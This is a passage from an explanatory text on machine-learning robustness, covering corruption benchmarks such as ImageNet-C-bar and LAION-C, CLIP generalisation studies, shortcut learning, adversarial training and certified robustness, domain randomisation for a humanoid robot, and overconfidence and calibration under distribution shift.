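Mintun and colleagues then used their feature space to build a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar. They designed 30 new disturbances, kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and set their strengths so that the two benchmarks were equally hard for an ordinary network. The table gives the average error of networks trained with several published augmentation methods.

| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar |
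|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, beats default training by 8.8 percentage points there but by only 1.1 on the new disturbances. AugMix, which combines many ordinary alterations, keeps more than half of its advantage. Five networks whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new benchmark is not simply harder.

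The researchers recommend splitting disturbances the way developers already split photographs, with some for training, some for choosing between methods and some for the final test. The disturbances in the final test should be unlike the others. ImageNet-C has only 15 disturbances, few enough that a method can fit them by accident.

### When the web is the training set

Testing networks on unfamiliar disturbances became harder once developers began training on images from across the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's disturbances. They easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed pictures. A network trained on this collection has therefore already seen the kinds of disturbance that ImageNet-C was meant to introduce only during testing.

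They therefore invented six disturbances that should be very rare on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Glitched slides parts of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with overlapping figures.
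- Stickers covers it with small patches of other photographs.

The new images scored about 70 against LAION on a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, compared with about 40 for the ImageNet-C images. The new images were also much harder for networks, which Li and colleagues take as further evidence that the images are unfamiliar. This is weaker evidence than the distance scores, because some of the new images would be hard for anyone. For example, stickers hide about two thirds of the object even at the lowest of the five strengths.

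The team tested 58 image models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024. They also collected 11,400 answers from 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each image. They again used 16 categories, but not the same ones as in 2018. The last two columns of the table show results for one large model before and after fine-tuning (further training) on 336,000 photographs with these six disturbances.

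| Disturbance | Average person | Best person | Best model | One model before fine-tuning | Same model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
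| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Averaged over all six disturbances, the best model scored 67.5%, the best people 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. GPT-4o scored 54.1%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, the kind of network used in the 2018 experiment, scored 19.9%. The comparison with the best people slightly favours the models, because each person worked on only two disturbances, so the best person was chosen from about six people and the best model from dozens. But several models also beat the average person by a wide margin, whereas in 2018 networks could only guess when the noise was unfamiliar.

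The gap between the last two columns measures how much accuracy a network loses when a disturbance is unmodelled. For vertical lines, the loss is 42 percentage points. The loss also depends on the strength of the disturbance. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 79.9% to 95.9% at the lowest strength of vertical lines, and from 19.4% to 90.0% at the highest. The information needed to recognise the object was still in the picture, but the network had not learned to use it before fine-tuning.

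The size of the gaps for geometric shapes and stickers is uncertain. The study also gives results for each strength separately, and for four disturbances these agree with the averages in the table to within two points. For geometric shapes and stickers, however, the separate results before fine-tuning average about 12% and 45%, while the table gives 64.4% and 24.6%.

Li and colleagues also compared which images the people and the models got wrong. They used error consistency, which corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

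κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which the person and the model are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If a person is right on half the images and a model on 60%, then p_e is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. If they agree on 65% of the images, κ is 0.3. The measured values mostly lay between 0.15 and 0.45, about the same as in earlier studies of older networks, so models' mistakes have not become much more like people's even though the models are far more accurate.

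### Better generalisation or wider exposure

This progress may have come from training on more varied images, if that teaches networks features that also work on disturbances absent from their training data. Or it may have come only from web images already including most of the disturbances researchers think of testing, so that fewer are unmodelled.

Two studies of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that matches images to captions, reached nearly opposite conclusions. CLIP does well on sketches and other drawings, which networks trained on ImageNet photographs handle badly. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in a standard test set of sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches with no similar training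 image and up to 69% on those with duplicates.

They then removed every training image that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet photograph was. This took out 8.3 million of about 200 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. Researchers judge such a score by its effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy expected from the ordinary test

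An ImageNet-trained network that matched this model on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. CLIP's effective robustness was therefore still about 31 percentage points after the removal, and the team concluded that close matches in the training data do not explain most of it.

However, removing the closest matches leaves most other sketches in place. To recognise a sketch of a dog, a network might combine what it learned from photographs of dogs with what it learned from sketches of cats. Many of the same researchers returned to the question in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or something in between, and used most of them to train a classifier that sorted the rest. At least 6.4% of the images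 in the earlier study's pruned training set were renditions.

They next trained CLIP models on collections of equal size, about 57 million images, and tested them on photographs and renditions.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

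When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on them fell by more than half. The proportion lost was similar for training sets of between 4 and 57 million images, so more photographs would probably not have closed the gap. This is strong evidence that exposure to renditions during training matters. Training on photographs still helped with renditions, since 17.8% accuracy is far above chance in tests with hundreds of classes, and the models that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

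The 17.8% figure may overstate the true amount. The sorting was about 98% precise, so up to about a million of the 57 million "photographs" may have been something else. Mintun's mixing test showed that even a tiny share of similar images can have a large effect. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) supports a middle position. It found that CLIP has a weak ability to recognise a class in a style in which it has never seen that class. Training on other classes in that style could narrow the gap to a model that had seen the exact combination, but did not close it.

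Results from 2026 fit the exposure reading better, though none of them settles the matter. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models that answer questions about images, under 133 combinations of disturbance and strength. On a test of visual perception, severe darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points, but mild "glass" blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered them by 8.1. Resizing and warping caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. The model with the largest loss scores about 40% with no image and 88% with a clean one, so the disturbance removed about 70% of what the image contributed. Turning the image upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 other disturbances at their highest strength.

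Dark and compressed pictures are common on the web, while upside-down ones are not. Exposure during training is therefore a plausible explanation, but Saxena and colleagues did not examine the models' training data. Some of the loss may also be an artifact. If a question asks which object is above another, turning the picture upside down changes the correct answer rather than just disturbing the image.

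Disturbances that are common in training data can still reduce accuracy. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026), blurring photographs of cars reduced CLIP's accuracy at naming the model of car from 64% to 31%. Two stronger networks fell from around 90% to 56%. All of them had trained on web images, many of which are blurred. But telling one model of car from another depends on small details, and blur may have erased some of them. Without a fine-tuned network for comparison, like the one in the LAION-C study, we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy better training could recover.

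If exposure matters most, the variety of the training data should count for more than the size of the network. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) found this pattern in models that analyse microscope images of tissue. Their robustness correlated only weakly with their number of parameters (0.15 to 0.55) and seemed to depend more on their design and the diversity of their training data. The study compared existing models that differed in many ways, so it cannot separate the effect of design from that of data diversity.

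LAION-C provides the best evidence that networks can generalise to new disturbances. Its disturbances were new, and the strongest models still recognised most of the objects. Yet fine-tuning on those disturbances raised the score of one of the stronger models by up to 43 points. Networks trained on web data generalise much better than ResNet-50 did in 2018, but they still do much better on disturbances they have seen. High scores on an old benchmark do not show how much is due to generalisation and how much to familiarity, because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a model can look robust when the benchmark merely resembles its training data.

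### Shortcut features

Many researchers explain these failures by shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. The chest drains in the X-ray study were one such feature. Training encourages shortcuts because the loss depends only on whether the answers are right, not on how the network reached them.

Suppose that fine surface detail identifies the object in 99% of training photographs, and its overall outline does so in 95%. A network that uses only the detail has a lower loss than one that uses only the outline. It could learn both, but once the detail has brought the loss close to zero, learning the outline barely reduces it further. If noise then hides the detail but leaves the outline visible, people can still name the object, but the network loses most of the information it uses. Training on the noise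 teaches the network either to use the outline or to remove that particular noise. A network that learns to remove the noise would work on the noise in the training set but could fail on any other, as the 2018 specialists did.

The best-known version of this explanation concerns texture. In 2019, Geirhos and others argued that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, such as the pattern of an animal's skin, while people rely on shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes this. Earlier researchers had shown networks pictures that combined one object's texture with another's shape, and recorded which object the network named. The 2025 study instead suppressed one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. It found that the networks had no inherent bias towards texture but relied strongly on local shape, meaning the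 form of small parts.

The features that networks relied on also varied by field. Models for everyday photographs prioritized shape, while those for satellite and aerial images were highly sensitive to texture. The method has its own weakness, because suppressing a feature reduces it without fully removing it, and some of the suppression resembles common augmentations. Still, noise damages small-scale detail whether that detail is called texture or local shape, so the general explanation does not depend on the claim about texture.

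A shortcut can also make a network look more robust than it is. At the highest strength, the stickers in LAION-C cover about 92% of the object, but some models still name it correctly. Li and colleagues think these models use the background that remains visible. Water suggests a boat, for instance, but relying on it would mislead the network about a boat on a trailer. The researchers also suggest that the best models now use several different cues, so they can still recognise an object when a disturbance destroys one cue.

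Shortcut learning is easier to propose as an explanation after a failure than to test beforehand, because almost any mistake can be described as relying on the wrong feature. Researchers can test the explanation by naming the feature in advance, removing or changing it, and checking whether accuracy falls as predicted.

### From synthetic disturbances to real ones

Almost all the disturbances so far were computer-generated. A sign reader in Norway meets real snow, which sticks to some parts of a sign, melts, and changes the light. Two studies from 2020 had different results on whether robustness to synthetic disturbances carries over to natural shifts, meaning changes that arise in real photographs. Taori and colleagues found little or no carry-over in most cases, while Hendrycks and colleagues found that some augmentation methods helped with real changes. Mintun and colleagues suggested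 that both could be right, because the two groups had used different synthetic and natural tests, and robustness should carry over only where the synthetic disturbance is close to the natural one.

Newer results on street scenes fit that suggestion. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the clear-weather images of Cityscapes. They tested each model on Cityscapes scenes altered with ImageNet-C's 15 disturbances and on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow, then measured how closely the two sets of scores matched across models.

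| Synthetic disturbance | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Synthetic snow looks unlike real snow to a person, but it predicted which models would do well on real snow. Synthetic fog did not predict which models would do well on real fog, and synthetic frost was a better predictor. ImageNet-C's brightness disturbance was a poor match for night, which is less surprising because it makes pictures lighter.

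Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic disturbances are a reliable stand-in for real ones on average. The correlation of 0.76, which accounts for about 58% of the variation in real-world scores, supports using synthetic tests to choose between models, with some room for error. It is not enough to predict how well a chosen model will do, because two sets of scores can be perfectly correlated even if every model does 20 points worse in real snow than in synthetic snow.

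The correlations also do not show whether training on synthetic disturbances helps with real ones. In one encouraging experiment, *CNS-Bench* (2025) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on an equal mixture of ordinary photographs and synthetic images in which conditions changed gradually. The network improved on a set of real photographs with shifted conditions and lost little accuracy on ordinary ones.

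*CNS-Bench* also found that the ranking of models can change with the strength of a disturbance, including for contrast in ImageNet-C. The model that performs best in light snow may not perform best in heavy snow, and an average over all strengths would hide the difference. For the sign reader, the developers could train on synthetic snow of many strengths and keep a small set of real snowy photographs for testing. If the sign reader is much less accurate on the real photographs than on the synthetic ones, the synthetic snow is still not realistic enough.

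## Training against a specified range of disturbances

Adding random synthetic snow to training photographs can teach a sign-reading network to cope with typical snowfall, but the network may still fail on an unlucky arrangement of flakes. Developers can guard against this with robust optimisation, which trains the network on the worst disturbance within a stated range, called the perturbation set.

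### The worst case within a limit

Let S(x) be the set of altered versions of a photograph x that the developers want to allow for. Training looks for the weights θ that

minimise over θ: average over examples (x, y) of { max over x′ in S(x) of L(h_θ(x′), y) }

Dietterich describes robust optimisation as a game against an adversary. An adversary without limits could paint every sign black, and the network would learn nothing useful. Developers therefore give the adversary a budget, often a single number ε that caps the size of the disturbance.

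A classifier with two inputs shows how this works. Let x₁ measure how closely a sign's outline matches an octagon, and x₂ how closely its fine detail matches a stop sign's lettering. The classifier answers "stop" if the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. If a disturbance can shift each input by at most ε, the most it can lower the score is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂|)

Suppose an ordinary stop sign has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.3, and the developers choose ε = 0.5. Classifier A has weights 1 and 4, and classifier B has weights 1 and 0.

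| Situation | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed sign | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Worst disturbance within the limit | −0.3 (wrong) | 0.5 |
| Snow lowers x₁ by 1.5 and leaves x₂ alone | 0.7 | −0.5 (wrong) |

With the usual loss, ordinary training selects A, because its loss on the undisturbed sign is 0.11, compared with 0.31 for B. Robust optimisation selects B, because its worst loss within the limit is 0.47, compared with 0.85 for A. But the snow shifts x₁ by three times the limit, and at that shift B misclassifies the sign while A still classifies it correctly. B withstands every disturbance in the set because it ignores the fine detail, but that detail was the only useful evidence left once snow had covered the outline.

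The formula for the largest drop also shows why small weights make a classifier more robust. Regularisation penalises large weights. Dietterich cites a proof that regularising a support vector machine, a kind of linear classifier, is equivalent to robust optimisation, with the strength of the penalty equal to the adversary's total budget.

### Adversarial training

No simple formula gives the worst disturbance for a deep network, so developers search for it. The most common limit applies to each colour value in the image, which runs from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 levels. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, credits Madry and colleagues with setting out the standard method, adversarial training, and with making 8/255 the usual limit for CIFAR-10. It works as follows:

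1. Take a training photograph and calculate, for each colour value, whether raising it would increase or reduce the loss.
2. Move every value by a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has gone past the limit.
4. Repeat the first three steps, often ten times in all.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered photograph.

With a limit of 8 and steps of 3, a value of 100 might move to 103, then 106, then 109, which is over the limit and so is reduced to 108. According to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), training with ten repeats takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training. A popular variant, TRADES, adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered photograph to a penalty for any difference between the network's probabilities for the altered and unaltered versions. Developers can then choose how much weight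 to give to robustness.

The search may miss the worst disturbance, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robustness. According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended networks with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and found that most of the original results were more than 10 percentage points too high.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled AutoAttack results for 186 robust networks published from 2018 to 2024. The table's last column compares each network's accuracy on ordinary images with that of the same or a similar design after ordinary training.

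| Images and limit | Average accuracy on ordinary images | Average accuracy under attack | Average cost in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network scored 75.3% under attack and 93.6% on ordinary images. The best network without robust training scored 99.5% on ordinary images, so the robust one made about 13 times as many mistakes on them. The ImageNet comparison is the most reliable of the three because Bunzel had a result for exactly the same design in every case, whereas he had to use a related design for more than half of the CIFAR networks.

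These limits are also small compared with most changes in a road sign's appearance. Snow that turns a red patch white can change a colour value by 200 levels, 25 times the CIFAR-10 limit.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate replaces the search with a proof that no disturbance in the set can change the network's answer for a particular input. One way to get such a proof is to limit how fast the network's score can change. If moving the input by a distance d can change the score f(x) by at most K × d, then the sign of the score cannot change within a distance of

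|f(x)| / K

For example, with a score of 0.6 and K = 2, no disturbance smaller than 0.3 can change the answer. With several labels, the certificate uses the smallest such distance across all comparisons between labels.

A small enough K is hard to find. Developers can multiply the limits for the separate layers, but the result may be far too high. Ten layers that can each double a change give K = 1,024, even if no actual input makes all ten do so at once. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoided this by building layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, so K is 1 however many layers there are. Their limit applies to the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one, counting each colour value as a coordinate.

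| Images | Limit | Accuracy on ordinary images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, same network | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, trained for the wider limit | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the answer is right and provably stable. As *LiST* (2026) explains, true robustness lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack when both are measured for the same set of disturbances. The CIFAR-10 results here and in Bunzel's table are for different sets, so they can't be combined to give a lower and upper limit. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a distance of 36/255 spread evenly over them would change each by only about two thirds of a level.

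Another method, randomised smoothing, averages the network's answers over many noisy copies of the input. Its guarantee is probabilistic, while the one from Hu and colleagues is certain. Both guarantee that the answer will stay the same within a specified range of disturbances, not that it is correct, so a network that misreads a stop sign can still have a valid certificate.

### Disturbances outside the set

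*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) examines how robust training affects performance on disturbances it did not include, and has since been extended to newer networks. Its disturbances include wood grain, coloured polygons, warping and snow, each with adjustable settings. A search picks the most harmful settings, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, which makes these tests much harder than the random snow and blur in ImageNet-C. The last column averages results over eight disturbances.

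| Network | Ordinary images | Attack within 4/255 | Unforeseen disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ConvNeXt-base, adversarial training at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Adversarial training helped ResNet-50 outside the set, but much less than inside it. How much it helps depends on the disturbance. For example, ConvNeXt-base scored 47.9% on wood grain and 2.5% on polygons. DINOv2, a large network trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, did best on the unforeseen disturbances but far worse than ConvNeXt-base within the pixel limit. It differs from the others in size, design and training data, so the comparison does not show which of these helped.

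Kaufmann and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10, adding an augmentation method called PixMix to adversarial training at 4/255 raised accuracy on unforeseen disturbances from 37.3% to 45.1% and accuracy on ordinary images from 89.3% to 91.4%.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a larger and more recent test, fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets against pixel changes of up to 4/255, using two versions of adversarial training and three fine-tuning schedules. The tests included attacks under three kinds of size limit, and common disturbances such as random noise, blur and snow. The best combination averaged about 66% over all the datasets and tests. On two of the datasets, the best networks stayed above 80% on every type of disturbance. These results are encouraging, but the average includes ordinary images and attacks under the same pixel limit as in training. The attacks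 outside that limit were still small changes to pixels rather than polygons or wood grain.

The study also found that networks that did well on one type of disturbance tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of about 0.8. As with synthetic and real snow, this correlation helps developers choose between networks but does not help them predict the networks' accuracy.

The same gap appears in computer security. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested four models that detect attacks in network traffic. Each scored well at recognising known families of attack after small alterations, up to a stated limit. When the researchers left a whole family out of training, average detection was lower than that score by 24 points for the best model, and by 65 and 72 points for the two neural networks, which had the largest gaps.

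### Randomising a simulator

Robot developers often use a milder version of the same idea. Learning to walk takes an enormous number of falls, so they train the controller in a simulator, where the physics is never quite right. In domain randomisation, they give each simulated robot slightly different physics and train one controller, or policy, for all of them. If p stands for the simulator's settings, training looks for the policy π that achieves

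maximum over π: average over p in the stated range of reward(π, p)

This objective measures average performance, while robust optimisation uses the worst case, so a policy can score well and still fail under some combinations of settings.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, used TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. Their standard version of domain randomisation varied these settings, among others:

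| Setting | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Floor friction | 0.6 to 1.4 times the default |
| Mass of each body part | 0.6 to 1.4 times the default |
| Centre of mass of each part | up to 3 cm either way |
| Motor strength | 0.8 to 1.2 times the default |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 0 to 10 milliseconds |

Training ran on 4,096 simulated robots at once. Each policy trained on about 980 million time steps, equivalent to roughly three months of continuous walking by one robot.

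### Physics that the simulator lacks

Randomisation can vary only the settings that the simulator has. Cha and colleagues show that changing a setting has the same effect as keeping it fixed and adding a torque, or turning force, at the robot's joints. The simulator's equations limit which torques can be added this way.

A single joint that turns horizontally illustrates the limit. Let I be its inertia, a its acceleration, v its speed, q its angle from a rest position, and u the motor's torque. If the real joint has extra inertia ΔI, extra damping c and a spring of stiffness k, then

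I × a = u − ΔI × a − c × v − k × q

Suppose a real joint has a spring, but the simulator can vary only inertia and damping. When the joint holds still away from its rest position, its acceleration a and velocity v are both zero, so the extra inertia ΔI and damping c exert no torque, but the spring still does. A policy trained on every possible value of ΔI and c will never have had to hold a joint against such a torque.

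Cha and colleagues tried to cover such effects by adding torques from a small neural network with random weights. These torques depended on what the robot was doing, as the torque from a spring would, and the weights changed at the start of every simulated walk. They compared this method with standard domain randomisation and with an existing method that adds random forces at the joints. In one test, the robot had to walk forward at 0.8 metres per second in a different simulator, first normally and then with springs in its joints.

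| Condition | Randomised settings | Random forces | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal robot | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Joint damping and friction at the top of the randomised range | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Springs in the joints | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

In a second test, the team combined soft ground, rough terrain and altered feet. They trained three copies of each policy from different random starting points. All three copies with randomised settings fell within six seconds. Two of the three with random forces fell within a minute, and all three with random networks were still walking after a minute.

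Going slightly beyond the range of a setting that the simulator did have was much less harmful. When the team widened the ranges by 10%, the success rate fell from 94.1% to 89.5% for the policy with randomised settings, and from 99.7% to 98.4% for the policy with random networks. This was a mild test, run at half the walking speed, and the friction values reported for it, 0.7 to 1.3 times the default, were within the training range.

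On the real robot, all the methods worked about equally well on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, every copy trained with randomised settings (standard domain randomisation) fell, while some copies trained with random forces and all copies trained with random networks completed the walk. However, standard domain randomisation was a weak baseline, reaching only about half the requested speed even with the normal robot in the second simulator. A better-tuned version might have done better on the mat too.

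Random networks still define a set of perturbations, though a broader one. In training, the added torque never exceeded 50 newton-metres at a joint. The test springs had a stiffness of 250 newton-metres per radian, so their torque exceeded that limit once a joint turned about 11 degrees from its rest position. This may be one reason even the best policy reached less than half the requested speed.

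### The cost of a wider range

Training against a wider set of disturbances helps cover the uncertainty about which ones a system will meet, but it also has drawbacks. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured these in the first version of the study of unforeseen disturbances. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet categories with increasingly wide pixel limits. In the last two columns, a score of 100 means that a network did as well as the best networks trained specifically against the disturbance in the test.

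| Pixel limit in training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Score on pixel-limit attacks | Average score on six unforeseen disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 level | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A limit of one level barely reduced accuracy on ordinary images and more than doubled the score on unforeseen disturbances. Raising the limit beyond about four to eight levels made the network worse on both. Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks were fitting the one type of disturbance too closely, much as classifier B stopped using the fine detail.

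For a policy that controls a machine, the cost is often caution. Suppose a delivery robot must always be able to stop within 2 metres. With friction μ and gravity g = 9.8 m/s², its highest safe speed is

v = √(2 × μ × g × 2 m)

which is 5.6 m/s on a dry floor with μ = 0.8 and 2.8 m/s on a wet one with μ = 0.2. A policy that has to be safe on both without knowing which it is on must drive at 2.8 m/s everywhere, even if only one floor in ten is wet.

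Developers can optimise for something between the average and the worst case, such as the average result over the worst 10% of trials. In Dietterich's illustration, this raised that average from 3.06 to 3.94 but gave up many of the best outcomes. He cites a proof that such a policy is also the best against an adversary who can make any sequence of events up to ten times as likely as the model predicts. The policy therefore guards against errors in the model's probabilities. Because the adversary can't add events that have zero probability in the model, the policy doesn't protect against physics the model omits.

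### Adapting during use

Much of the lost performance comes from using one fixed response for every condition. If the delivery robot could measure friction as it drove, it could travel at 5.6 m/s on dry floors and 2.8 m/s on wet ones. With one floor in ten wet, its speed averaged across floors would be 5.3 m/s, nearly double the cautious policy's speed.

TOCABI's policy includes a network with memory that could support this. It compresses the robot's recent sensor readings into 24 numbers, which the policy uses along with the current readings. During training, a second network must use those numbers to reconstruct hidden facts, including the extra torques and whether each foot is touching the ground. The policy can therefore respond to signs of a heavy leg or a slippery floor without anyone measuring mass or friction. The comparison between the three training methods does not show how much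 this memory contributed.

A robot that adapts needs time to notice a change. Dietterich describes a standard approach, which compares the most recent readings with those just before them. TOCABI's policy makes 125 decisions a second, so waiting for 50 new readings would take 0.4 seconds. That is as long as its quickest step, and a robot can fall in one step. The memory network is also limited by having learned in simulation. It can recognise a slippery floor because it trained on many, but it may mistake a spring in the joint for extra weight and respond wrongly.

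### What a guarantee covers

A certificate proves something about a network's behaviour under a specified set of disturbances, but it doesn't show whether that set matches what the network will meet in use. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a study of robustness standards under the EU's AI Act, advises choosing the disturbances to test from the use case, the data and the model. For a system that reads signs in Norway, these would include snow, dirt and low sun. Limits on pixel changes are popular partly because they are easy to define and to search, and no one has an equally simple formula for all the ways snow can change a sign's appearance.

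A set of disturbances can also be too wide, because the guarantee is useful only if the right answer is the same throughout the set. If the limit is so loose that a "30" sign can turn into an "80" sign, a network that provably gives the same answer for both must be wrong about at least one of them.

Suppose a sign reader has a certified accuracy of 95% for a set of disturbances, and a share q of the signs it meets have disturbances outside the set. If these fall equally on all kinds of sign, its accuracy in use is at least

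(1 − q) × 95%

This is about 92% if q is 3%, and 57% if q is 40%. The true accuracy may be much higher, since the network will read some of the other signs correctly, but the certificate does not show how many. It also does not give a value for q, which developers can estimate only by recording what the system encounters on the road.

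## Whether a network can tell that an input is unfamiliar

A sign reader would be safer if it could recognise signs that its training and certificates do not cover, because the car could then slow down or ask a person for help. The probability the network gives to its answer often stays high even when a sign looks like nothing in the training photographs, so this obvious signal of unfamiliarity is unreliable.

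### Why confidence can stay high far from the data

Consider a classifier that tells stop signs from give-way signs using a single feature, x. In the training data, stop signs lie around x = 1 and give-way signs around x = −1. Suppose training produces this rule:

p(stop) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

The classifier gives "stop" a probability of 88% at x = 1, where the typical stop signs are, and 50% at x = 0. At x = 5, far from all the training examples, it gives 99.995%. The formula measures an input's distance from the boundary between the two labels, not its distance from the training examples. Dietterich's insect classifier had the same problem. It labelled leaves as insects because the regions for its 54 labels filled the whole space of images.

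The classifier also misses anything unusual in a feature it doesn't use. If the shape of the pole is the same for both kinds of sign, training gives pole shape no weight. A sign with x = 1 on a pole unlike any in the training data still gets 88%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in deep networks too. Their theorem covers networks built from the (x)₊ units described earlier, known as ReLU units. Such a network eventually becomes linear along any straight path. The gap between the highest score and the others then keeps growing, and for almost every input x there is a label k for which

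p(label k | αx) → 1 as α → ∞

The theorem requires only that no two labels' scores have exactly the same slopes in any of the network's linear regions. Dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't help, because the gap between scores still grows without limit.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but Hein and colleagues found high confidence on images too. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed random noise, although none of its labels were right for the house numbers or the noise. They also multiplied noise images by a constant until the network was 99.9% confident. When they moved the pixel values back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

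Some classifiers do give low-confidence predictions far from the training data. A radial basis function network adds up terms of the form e^(−γ × distance²), one for each training example. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and each of the K labels gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues described proving the same for a class of neural networks as an important open problem.

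### Calibration under shift

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 88% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 88% should be correct. Developers often correct an overconfident network with temperature scaling, which divides all its scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. With two labels, a score gap of 4 gives a probability of 98%. If such answers are right only 88% of the time on held-out photographs, setting T to 2 halves the gap and lowers the probability to 88%.

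In snow, answers with the same score gap might be right only 70% of the time. The developers would then need a T of about 4.7, but they can't discover this without labelled photographs of snowy signs. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019) tested this problem on a large scale with increasingly strong disturbances. Calibration generally worsened as the disturbances grew stronger, whichever method was used. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test data but lost its advantage on disturbed data. Deep ensembles performed best in most of the tests.

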